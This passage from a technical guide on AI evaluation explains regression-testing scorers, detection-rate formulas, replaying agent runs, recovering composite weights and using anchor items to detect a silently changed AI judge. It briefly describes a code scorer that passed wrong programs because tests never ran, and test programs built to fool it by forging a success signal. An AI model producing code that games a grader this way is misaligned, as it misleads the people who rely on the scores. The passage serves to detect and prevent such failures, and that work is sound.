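When a hash changes, the owner can rescore stored outputs with the edited scorer and check whether any score differs from the one already known. Outsiders rarely have the outputs, but they can recompute the composite and check its weights if the owner publishes component scores.

### Rerunning the scorer after every edit

Programmers call the insider's version a regression test. The company saves a set of outputs with the score each should get. Whenever an engineer edits a scorer, updates a library or changes a setting, a script rescores the whole set and compares the results with the saved scores. If any score differs, the script blocks the release until someone explains why. If the company intended the change, it saves the new scores, raises the version number and announces the change.

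The script has to compare scores output by output, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If an edit makes the judge accept five paraphrases it used to reject and reject five right answers it used to accept, A's correctness stays at 0.80. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found changes in both directions in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose owners had revised the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 stored conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and the models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, as well as the net change.

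It also recommends saving each raw output with its question number before any scorer processes it. The scorer then adds the answer it extracted, its verdict, the reason for any failure and its own version. A company that saved only the extracted letter "C" could not test a new extraction rule later, because it would no longer have the text around the letter.

### Which outputs to keep

Most answers a scorer grades are ordinary, but scorers tend to fail on unusual ones. The table lists outputs the company could store for its three scorers.

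| Kind of output | Example | Score to require |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A right answer in A's usual wording | Correctness 1 |
| Borderline | A right answer of 401 words | Brevity 0, not a negative number |
| Malformed | A table that opens but never closes | Format 0 |
| Empty | No text at all | 0 on every component |
| Deliberately wrong | A neat, confident answer with the wrong refund period | Correctness 0 |

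Two of these would expose faults in the company's present formula, which calculates brevity as 1 − words/400. A 500-word answer gets −0.25 for brevity. An empty answer gets full marks, which earns it 0.20 on the composite, although the company never decided that it should.

The set of stored outputs should also include error messages. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) report running GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity. The test limited answers to five tokens, but the provider required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation program stored the error messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D, and found enough matches to report an accuracy of 0.3%.

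### Old scores can be wrong

A regression test detects only changes from the saved scores, so if those scores came from a faulty scorer that nobody checked, the test will pass as long as the fault remains.

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found such a fault while repeating an evaluation of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 Python problems. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval, where each problem has a function that tests the solution. An early scorer could define this function without calling it, in which case the tests never ran and a wrong program could pass. Fetanat doesn't say how many false passes this caused and leaves the early scores out of the results.

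Scoring outputs whose correct scores were independently known would have revealed the problem. Fetanat's final scorer counts a pass only if it receives a success signal after the tests have finished. It passed all 421 reference solutions and failed every program written to fool it, including programs that returned nothing, exited normally without a solution, or forged the success signal.

Reference solutions also reveal when a scorer fails correct answers. Another scorer from the original study could not process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them 0, so the reference solutions to those problems would have failed. When Fetanat rescored the same answers with the final scorer, the untrained model's single-attempt pass rate rose from 31.8% to 33.7%. The most heavily damaged version's rate rose from 10.8% to 11.4%, so the correction widened the gap between them.

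*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including controlled perturbations, which are outputs altered in a known way, when testing judges before each release. Fetanat tried this on a larger Qwen model that judged programs by reading them. He added one surplus bracket to nearly all of 13,472 answers, which stopped the altered programs from running. The judge still approved 60.2% of the altered answers, down from 84.1% of the same answers before he altered them.

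The headline score, which counted a problem as solved if the judge approved at least one of 32 attempts, fell only from 96.2% to 91.9%, although the true figure was 0%. A company that tested its judge only with this score would have missed most of the damage.

### How many outputs to keep

Suppose an edit changes the scores of a share p of all outputs. A randomly chosen output escapes the change with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen outputs all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reveals the change is therefore

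chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rescoring 300 stored outputs has about a 95% chance of revealing an edit that affects 1% of outputs. The chance falls to 26% if the edit affects one output in a thousand, and to 3% if it affects one in ten thousand. For a 95% chance of detecting an edit that affects a fraction p of outputs, the company needs to rescore roughly 3/p outputs, or 30,000 when the edit affects one in ten thousand.

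A well-chosen edge case catches a rare fault far more reliably than a random sample does. If the fault affects only empty answers, and one answer in ten thousand is empty, rescoring a single stored empty answer reveals it every time. But the company can only choose cases that someone has thought of, so it also needs a random sample to catch common faults that nobody expected.

The share p includes only outputs whose score changes. If a scorer starts failing every answer to a question, a stored wrong answer won't reveal the change, because its score was already 0. The company should therefore keep at least one right answer and one wrong answer to every question.

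The formula also assumes independent draws. Suppose someone damages the answer key for one of the company's 100 questions, which changes the score of every answer to that question. If the 300 stored outputs are ten answers each to 30 randomly chosen questions, the chance of detection is 30%, not the 95% the formula gives. Storing three answers to each of the 100 questions would guarantee detection.

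### Old outputs and new outputs

Rescoring uses the same outputs, so any difference in the score must come from the scoring. Asking a system to answer again changes the outputs, which can change the score even if nobody has edited the scorer.

A company that releases a new system and a new scorer together needs both steps. Suppose A's correctness rises from 0.80 to 0.84 after such a release, and the company rescores A's old answers with the new scorer and gets 0.85. The new scorer added 0.05, and the new answers scored 0.01 lower than the old ones. On 100 questions, that drop is one answer and may be chance. Without rescoring the old answers, the company would have credited the new system with an improvement.

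Fetanat's study lacks this middle figure. Two of the three models had received extra training. In the original run, 0.4% of their answers were invalid Python, but when Fetanat generated new answers from the released files, the shares were 63% and 67%. The judge's scores for these two models fell by only about three points. Fetanat can't tell how much of that drop came from the answers and how much from changes in the judging, because he did not have the judge rescore the old answers, which still exist. The cause of the damage is also unknown, because the original study kept no hashes of the model files.

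Berriche and colleagues separated the two kinds of comparison in their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered 48,662 questions and ten models. The table gives the largest effect they found for each of six choices. The first three rows compare scores for identical outputs, and the last three required new outputs.

| Choice | Model and benchmark | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
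| Answer extraction | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Treatment of unreadable answers | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Partial credit | Qwen3.6, CTI-Bench | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| Signal that ends the answer | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Length limit | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Randomness of word choice | Primus-Merged, CyberMetric | 17.2% | 57.2% |

Primus-Merged often wrote the correct letter and then an explanation. One extraction rule required the whole response to match the answer key, while another required only the beginning to match. RedSage-Bench reports both results and a third, but doesn't say which is official.

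Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the causes of software flaws, and both were right. The benchmark left out the other 998 and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. On questions about who carried out an attack, answers got partial credit if they named a hacker group related to the real attacker.

These are extreme cases. The median difference among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule was 1.3 points. Berriche and colleagues also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescore stored answers from nine models. It agreed with the original judge, GPT-5.4, on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, though, so the judges had little room to disagree.

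Rescoring can't recover an answer the model never wrote. In RedSage-Bench, the program stopped Qwen3.6 at its first line break, which came before the answer, so the stored outputs are empty. The owner can find this fault by looking at the outputs, but has to run the model again to fix it.

### Rescoring agents

A scorer can rescore an answer to a question from the stored text alone. But if an agent changed a database or a simulated shop, the scorer has to repeat the recorded actions in the same environment before grading the result.

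Liu rescored stored outputs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. On a test in which agents change flight bookings, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below one written for the test, on average over nine models. But the test grades a conversation only if it ends in a certain way, and the general agent often ended its conversations differently. The test therefore graded only 51% of them, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded every conversation by the test's own rule. The general agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap closed.

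Much of this gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by leaving it alone. On tasks that require a change, the increase was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu also tested the method on conversations that the leaderboard had already graded. The replay reproduced the stored result for 97% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 84% of the general agent's. Most of the general agent's mismatches were passes that the replay marked as failures, so the regraded 0.43 may be slightly too low.

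A faulty replay can also make a correct score look wrong. τ²-bench's command for regrading old conversations chooses the type of environment by checking for one agent name. Four files of telecom tasks came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command built an environment without the tools the recorded actions needed, and the files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual actions but still returned a score. Another file, recorded under the expected name, kept its old score, which pointed to the name check as the cause. Liu suggests that such a command should stop once too many replayed actions produce responses that differ from the recorded ones.

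### Trying other rules on stored data

An owner who can reproduce the known scores can then try other scoring rules on the same data. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. The benchmark's composite score weights completing the experiment at 0.15, accuracy at 0.35 and showing the behaviour patterns typical of people at 0.50. A pattern earns 1 if it is statistically significant, 0.5 if it is in the right direction but not significant, and 0 otherwise.

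Fernandez and colleagues first recomputed all the stored scores with this rule and got identical values. They then tried three finer-grained rules. The average pattern score of the four models fell from 0.490 to between 0.357 and 0.458, depending on the rule. The score of a program that presses random keys fell by a similar amount, so the gap between it and the models' average changed by at most 0.021. The models' ranking stayed the same.

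The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the grading rule, but the scores do. With a weight of 0.50, a drop from 0.490 to 0.357 lowers a 100-point composite by almost seven points. If the owners had switched rules silently, readers comparing old and new scores would have thought newer agents behaved less like people.

Stored data are sometimes the only way to apply a new scoring rule to an old model. Fernandez and colleagues could not include grok-4.1-fast, one of the models in CogArena's pilot study, in the repeated sessions because the service they used to run their models no longer offered it.

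### Recovering the weights from outside

If the owner has announced the weights, an outsider can recompute the composite by multiplying each component score by its weight and adding the results. If the company publishes 0.73 for A instead of 0.68, something other than rounding has changed. The same check on published component scores can expose mistakes such as the scale error in the CODS 2025 competition.

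If the weights are secret, the outsider can solve for them. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of correctness, format and brevity, and assume that they add up to 1. Replacing w₃ with 1 − w₁ − w₂ gives one equation for each system:

A: 0.50 + 0.30w₁ + 0.10w₂ = composite of A

B: 0.95 − 0.40w₁ = composite of B

Solving with the original composites of 0.68 and 0.75 recovers the first weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the published composites change to 0.73 and 0.67 while the component scores stay the same, the outsider can solve again and find the new weights, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, without any help from the company.

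Rounding makes this less precise. A composite published to two decimals can be off by 0.005. That error in B's composite moves w₁ by 0.005/0.40 = 0.0125. To keep A's equation true, w₂ must move three times as far in the opposite direction, by 0.0375. An equal error in A's composite moves w₂ by another 0.05. The true weight of format could therefore be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.39, even if the component scores are exact. Publishing a third decimal would narrow the range tenfold.

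More systems also help. With more equations than unknowns, no weights will fit all the rounded scores exactly, so the outsider looks for those that minimise

sum over all systems of (published composite − w₁ × correctness − w₂ × format − w₃ × brevity)²

Statisticians call this method least squares. Rounding errors partly cancel out as the number of systems grows, provided the systems have different strengths. If format and brevity rise and fall together in every system, the fit shows their combined weight but not the weight of each.

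CogArena publishes its figures precisely enough that the weights in its composite score can be calculated from two results. The random program completed every experiment, so its completion score is always 1. In a game about combining elements, it scored 0.298 on accuracy and 0 on patterns, for a composite of 25.42. In a test of memory for images, it scored 0.001 on accuracy and 0.331 on patterns, for a composite of 31.59. If the weights sum to 1, these results give weights of 0.15 for completion, 0.35 for accuracy and 0.50 for patterns. The same weights reproduce the program's composites on six other tasks to within 0.03 points.

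On the remaining two tasks, the same weights give about 25 points, but the published composites are about 38. These tasks have no accuracy score, and Fernandez and colleagues explain that they split its weight between the other two components. Even without that explanation, an outsider could have told from the 13-point difference that a different rule applied there.

### Where recomputing fails

The assumption that the weights add up to 1 can be wrong. When an engineer mistyped the company's format weight as 0.20, the published composites became 0.62 and 0.66. Solving the two equations gives a weight of −0.98 for format and 1.25 for brevity. These values are absurd, so the outsider knows something is wrong. The outsider needs a third system to find the real weights without assuming they add up to 1.

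A nonlinear rule can make the equations give wrong weights that look more believable. If the company switched to the weighted geometric mean, A would score 0.67 and B 0.72, and the equations would give weights of about 0.58, −0.03 and 0.45. These fit both systems exactly, although the company doesn't use them. Checking them against the useless system C, which has 5% correct answers and full marks for layout and length, would reveal the mistake, because they predict a composite of 0.45 and its geometric mean is 0.22. An outsider who suspects a geometric mean can take logarithms of all the scores, which turns the rule back into a weighted sum, as long as no score is 0. The minimum rule has no weights to recover.

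An outsider can't use any of these methods unless the company publishes the component scores. The methods also can't detect a change inside a component. If the company replaces 20 of the 100 questions with harder ones, the correctness score falls, but the recovered weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The company itself can rescore stored answers only for the 80 questions that remain, because no system has answered the new ones yet.

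The insider's rule of requiring identical results also fails if the scorer is a judge whose verdicts vary between calls. Fetanat had the Qwen judge rescore 1,280 stored answers at its least random setting, and four verdicts changed. A strict regression test would have blocked the release even though nobody had edited anything.

The company could allow a few differences, but it should first find out how much agreement to expect by chance. When Fetanat compared the new verdicts with old ones from other questions, 76% still matched, because the judge approved most answers. So even if 90% of the new verdicts match the old ones, there may still be a serious fault.

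## Using fixed anchor items to detect a changed AI judge

A provider can change a hosted judge without renaming it, by replacing the model, editing the instructions added to each request, or moving to serving software that rounds numbers differently. The judge's scores also vary between calls, so the owner can't require identical scores and needs a test that distinguishes a change in the judge from ordinary variation.

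That variation can be large. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) measures it by having a judge score the same responses repeatedly with only the random seed changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models mark student essays out of 1,000, three times each. Repeated marks from the same judge for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, so a 60-point drop when one essay is marked again is weak evidence that the judge has changed. Part of the variation came from the temperature setting of 0.7. At temperature 0, the variance between repeats fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge.

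### Scoring the same items again

An anchor set is a fixed collection of items that the judge rescores at intervals. To build one, the company chooses some stored answers, has people score them, and has the judge score them on the day it enters service. At each interval, for example every month, the company sends the judge the same answers with the same prompt and settings, then subtracts the judge's original score for each answer from its new score. Because the answers haven't changed, a consistent difference must come from the judge or the software around it.

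The company could detect a change without the human scores by comparing the judge's new scores with its earlier ones. It needs the human scores to find out whether the new scores are better or worse, and to correct them.

Let d̄ be the average of the n differences and s their standard deviation. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

Suppose a judge marks 18 anchor essays an average of 40 points lower than before, and the differences have a standard deviation of 60 points. The standard error is 60/√18 = 14.1 points, so t is −2.83. With 18 items, an unchanged judge gives a t value beyond ±2.11 only 5% of the time, so the company should investigate.

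Using the same essays both times matters because a judge's marks vary much more between essays than between repeated markings of the same essay. In Sunkavalli's data, one judge's marks for different essays have a standard deviation of roughly 140 points. A company that drew new essays for each check would need about 190 per check to detect a 40-point shift as reliably as 18 anchors do.

### How many anchors to keep

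The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift d that the company wants to detect:

n = ((z_alpha/2 + z_power) × s/d)²

The first z value sets the rate of false alarms. For a 5% rate, it is 1.96, because a normally distributed average falls more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time when there is no real shift. The second z value sets the power, the chance of detecting a real shift of size d. For 80% power, it is 0.84, so the true shift has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.80 × s/√n and solving for n gives the formula.

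With s = 60 points, detecting a 40-point shift requires (2.80 × 60/40)² ≈ 18 anchors, and detecting a 15-point shift requires about 126. Halving the shift quadruples the number of anchors needed. Small sets need about two more anchors than the formula gives, because the company has to estimate s from the same data.

The 60-point figure is close to what call-to-call noise alone would produce in Sunkavalli's study, since the difference between two single marks has a standard deviation of √2 × 43 ≈ 61. Averaging three marks per essay would cut this to about 35. But a new version of a judge usually changes the marks of individual essays by different amounts, as well as shifting the average. Using three marks per essay, Sunkavalli measured standard deviations of 47 to 104 points between versions. Detecting a 40-point shift takes 11 anchors at the lower figure and 54 at the higher one. A company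 that estimates s by running the same judge twice will miss the variation between versions and keep too few anchors.

Detecting a change takes many more anchor items if the judge returns only right or wrong. Suppose the company wants to detect any judge change that moves its composite by 0.02. Correctness has a weight of 0.5, so this is a shift of 0.04 in correctness. If a new judge accepts 6% of answers that the old one rejected and rejects 2% that it accepted, the differences between the two judges' scores on each answer have a standard deviation of 0.28, and the formula gives 385 anchor items.

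Each check also risks a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly checks at 5% would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. The company can divide the 5% by 12, which raises the first z value to 2.87 and the number of anchors needed to detect a 40-point shift to 31, up from 18.

### Five known version changes

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, shows how large the shifts between versions can be. It covers 12 judges and 2,377 essays, of which 977 are practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 are English school essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, but controls the only dated record of this. Five comparisons paired an older model with a newer one from the same developer. The table gives the change in the average mark on the Brazilian essays, which are marked on a 1,000-point scale.

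| Old judge | New judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. If essay marks made up 15% of a 100-point composite, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower the composite by two points without any change in the essays.

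After the registered analysis, Sunkavalli drew random anchor sets from the marked essays to see how many a monitor would need. With 20 anchors, each marked three times by both versions, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 anchors, and with that many the test detected it 99% of the time. When the version had not changed, the test gave a false alarm in 4% to 6% of trials. The study's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so the 60 calls needed for one version to mark 20 anchors three times would cost about 25 cents at the average price.

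These were known version changes, and Sunkavalli chose which models to compare. The results show that a small anchor set can detect shifts of the size that new versions cause, but they don't establish how often providers make hidden updates or how large those updates are.

Sunkavalli also kept canary items, a smaller fixed set for checking that a judge is still the same. Every judge was due to mark these 12 separate essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. The provider refused all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 because it had classed the model as a legacy version and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. This was not a hidden update, and any ordinary request would have revealed it.

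One of the registered hypotheses, "silent drift", was that a new version of a judge would shift the average mark while its agreement with human markers stayed the same. This is different from a silent scoring change. The hypothesis was plausible because some measures of agreement, such as correlation, ignore severity. The 12 judges' correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

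The data refuted the hypothesis. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, and the fifth was inconclusive. An owner could therefore monitor agreement instead of the average mark, but this works less well. With 20 anchors, an agreement test detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it would not have shown whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

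### A worse system or a stricter judge

A company that monitors live answers may see the average score fall before its next scheduled anchor check. Either the assistant has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing anchors into the stream of live answers to find out which.

In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every live answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. A statistical test raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. After every few live answers, the strong judge also scores an anchor, drawn at random from a set with human labels, and a second test tracks the gap between its anchor scores and those labels. A worse assistant lowers the scores of live answers but can't affect the anchor scores, whereas a changed judge can affect both.

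The second test has to allow for repeated checking. A common method compares the latest anchor gaps with the baseline after every new observation and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison can raise a false alarm, and twenty independent comparisons would raise at least one 64% of the time. The risk grows more slowly when successive comparisons share most of their data, as they do here, but it keeps growing. When Li ran this method on simulated streams with no change, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

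Li's alternative is an anytime-valid test, which limits the total risk of a false alarm however often someone looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. Li rescales the gap between judge and human to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means agreement. The test starts with a wealth of 1. To bet that the judge has become more lenient, it multiplies the wealth after each anchor by

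1 + stake × (gap − baseline gap)

The stake may depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge is unchanged, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of turning 1 into 100 through fair bets is at most 1%, no matter how long the betting goes on. Li runs ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

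Suppose the baseline gap is 0.50, the stake is 1, and a new judge raises every score by 0.20, which moves the gap to 0.60. If every anchor had exactly this gap, the wealth would grow by 10% with each anchor and pass 100 after 49 anchors. With one anchor for every five positions in the stream, that takes about 245 positions. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers with human ratings, in simulated streams of 1,200 positions with a change at position 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the same model got a stricter prompt, which lowered scores by up to 0.152. In an artificial condition, all scores dropped by 0.25 on average. The table compares Li's test with repeated significance tests and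 with Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes. Delays are median values, measured in stream positions.

| Test | False alarms | New model | Stricter prompt | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid test | 3% | 97%, after 498 | 97%, after 370 | 97%, after 120 |
| Repeated significance tests | 75% | 73%, after 130 | 73%, after 138 | 73%, after 40 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, after 555 | 65%, after 530 | 100%, after 295 |

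Repeated significance tests raised alarms quickly, but in 16 of 60 streams they did so before the judge had changed. The anytime-valid test has a low error rate but takes longer to detect a change. If the company evaluated 50 answers a day, a delay of 498 positions would be about ten days. On the second dataset, which contains summaries of online posts, the test detected the new model in 83% of streams and the other two changes in every stream.

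A stricter judge can set off both alarms, so the company also has to decide whether the judge or the system has changed. Under Li's rule, it blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or if it follows the quality alarm within a set number of positions, called the guard window. Otherwise it blames the system. With a window of 50, the system was wrongly blamed in 29 of 120 streams in which the stricter prompt had come into use. A window of 300 reduced this to 10, and to none for the summaries. The only drawback of the longer window is that the company has to wait longer before acting on a quality alarm.

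These results used 200 anchors and scored one at every fifth position. When Li used only 50 and scored one at every twentieth position, the quality alarm usually came long before the anchor alarm. In 48 of 60 streams where the only change was the artificial drop applied to the judge, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system. A company with too few anchors might therefore roll back an assistant that was working properly.

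The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was a weaker test of the rule than it seems. The new model gave higher scores, and the quality test checks only for lower ones, so it was unlikely to flag the system, as Li points out. The rule also attributes the change in scores to the judge when both the judge and the system have changed. The company then has to correct for the new judge and check the system again.

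### Shifts in level, ranking and resolution

An average can hide most of the differences between a new judge's scoring and the old one's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine learning research proposals. They fixed each model's parameters so that no provider could change them during the study. They used 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws, and compared the results with results from a larger pool.

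A change in the judge can affect the scores of the anchor items in three ways. In a shift of origin, all scores rise or fall together and the ranking stays the same. In a change of order, some items overtake others. In a loss of resolution, the judge gives nearly everything the same score. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. The overlap column compares the top 30% of proposals under each version of the judge.

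| Versions compared | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Best 30% that differ | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter, and the Qwen and Mistral results contradict it. Gemma's shift on the pool could be due to chance. Newer judges are not necessarily more accurate either. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audited eight judges, including four successive releases from the developer MiniMax, and found no robust gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

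Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed only in turning its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the problem did not occur when the model judged code. To a company that monitored only the average score, the model would have looked like a moderately more lenient judge.

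Part of the turnover in the best 30% is noise, because rescoring the pool with the same version gives a somewhat different group. To measure this noise, Zhang and Yang ran every judge twice. For Qwen, changing the version replaced 12 percentage points more of the group than rerunning the same version did. The difference was 35 points for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

They also tested whether the old and new judges differed only in knowledge by giving both the same list of facts about each proposal. This should have closed the gap if missing knowledge had caused it. The gap hardly changed, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. However, the relevant lists covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, so better information might still narrow the gap.

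### When to recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Recalibration means converting one judge version's scores to the other's scale with a formula fitted on the anchors. The simplest formula adds a constant. If the new judge scores the anchors 133 points lower on average, the owner adds 133 to each new score.

Calibrating each version of the judge on anchor items works well for averages. Sunkavalli simulated a group of students whose essays were marked by Sonnet 4.5 and then by Sonnet 4.6. Without a correction, the group would have appeared to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human marks reduced the apparent decline to 0.1 points on average, and a single calibration was off by no more than 13 points 95% of the time.

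Calibration improves individual scores less. Over all judges, the typical error against the human marks was 191 points before calibration, 167 after adding a constant based on 10 essays, and 160 with 100 essays. A formula that also stretched the scale reduced it to 154. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks taken as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

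A formula of this kind cannot correct for a change in how the judge ranks proposals. Suppose the old judge gave proposals X and Y a 6 each, and the new judge gives X a 5 and Y an 8. Because the formula uses only the old score, it must give both proposals the same result. If the old scores were instead 7 for X and 6 for Y, the formula could put Y ahead only by converting a 7 to a lower score than a 6, which would also reverse other pairs that should keep their order.

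Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was much stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient on the rest. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct both shifts. Stretching the scale could correct both if the old scores had closely followed the reviewers' ratings, but a linear fit on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the differences between the two versions' scores. It removed similarly little for Qwen, even though Qwen 3.6 was on average more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on both weak and strong proposals.

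Zhang and Yang therefore recommend a sequence of checks on about 200 judge calls before a new judge enters service.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge's scores |
| Ranking | The versions' rankings agree less than repeated rankings by either version alone | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
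| Origin | More than 10% of pass or fail decisions differ | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The researchers chose the thresholds partly after seeing data, then tested them on two pairs of hosted models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the checks for resolution and pass decisions pointed to recalibration. The two versions disagreed on 33% of pass decisions in the pool, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. Recalibration could not change which proposals ranked highest, because the formula preserves their order.

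The ranking check is stricter than Zhang and Yang's conclusions. The two Qwen versions' rankings agreed with each other less than repeated rankings by either version did, and the same was true of the two GPT versions on the anchors. Applied literally, the table would require rescoring in both cases, but Zhang and Yang treat them mainly as shifts of origin. The choice should depend on how the owner uses the scores. Recalibration may be enough for a chart of monthly averages, but an owner who publishes a ranking should rescore every system's stored outputs with the new judge.

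Recalibrating also changes the scoring specification, because the correction is part of the normalisation. The company should announce the new judge and the formula, and publish the anchors' old and new scores so that others can check the correction.

### Anchors that mislead

An anchor set predicts the effect on other items only if it resembles them. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated the Gemma shift almost threefold. For the GPT pair, they understated the shift as 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on the pool, and the rate of disagreement on pass decisions as 12.5%, when the true rate was 33%. An owner who relied on the anchors alone could have made an unnecessary correction for Gemma and too small a correction for the GPT pair.

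Recalibration is especially risky when the anchors have a narrow range of scores. Gemma 3 gave all the anchors between 6 and 8 points, so they provided little information about how the versions differed on weak proposals. A straight line fitted to 24 of the anchors had a slope of 2.5. Applying it to other proposals increased the average difference from 0.055 to 0.743 standard deviations.

The company should therefore include good, bad and borderline answers from every important topic. In Zhang and Yang's tests, 16 to 24 anchors chosen this way gave the same diagnosis as the full 48 at least 94% of the time for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. When eight anchors were chosen at random, 62% of draws lacked enough sound and flawed items to run the resolution check. These numbers apply to the broad diagnosis, and measuring a small shift still takes as many anchors as the sample-size formula gives.

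A change can also affect only one topic. Suppose refunds make up a tenth of the anchors and a new judge is stricter only about them. A 40-point drop in refund scores then lowers the overall average by 4 points. The company can test each topic separately, but each test needs enough anchors of its own. Li pooled all topics to save anchors and acknowledges that this makes the method weaker against such local changes.

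Anchors can leak into a judge's training data if the owner publishes them or the provider keeps the requests. A new judge trained on the anchors' human scores may reproduce those scores perfectly even though its scores for other answers have shifted. Leaked anchors could also cause a false alarm if the judge's scores change only on the anchors.

Researchers have only weak tests for whether a judge saw the texts during training. Sunkavalli gave 11 of the judges the first 150 words of essays and checked whether the judges could continue the text word for word. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection raised suspicion, but a model may have learned from an essay without being able to recite it. Zhang and Yang asked their judges to identify proposals by title. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% and Qwen 3.5 only 12%, and the two versions disagreed somewhat more about recognised proposals.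 Those proposals were also older and better rated, which could explain the extra disagreement.

The owner can keep the anchors private and replace some of them regularly. The same judge should score both the old and new anchors in at least one check, so that the owner can connect the two series of scores. Replacement also helps when human standards change. If the company shortens its refund period, an answer that people once marked right may become wrong, and a judge that correctly applies the new policy will seem to have drifted because it disagrees with the old label.

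Even a representative, private set of anchor items may not reveal that the judge model has been replaced if the new model gives similar scores. Tests on the raw text of its replies might still detect the change.

### New kinds of cases, same judge

Steady anchor scores don't guarantee that the judge still scores current answers correctly. Li studied a change in the judge, which anchors reveal, and called it "judge drift". Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the same term for a loss of agreement with human scores, which can occur with an unchanged judge because the cases have changed. Anchors can't reveal a problem with cases they don't contain.

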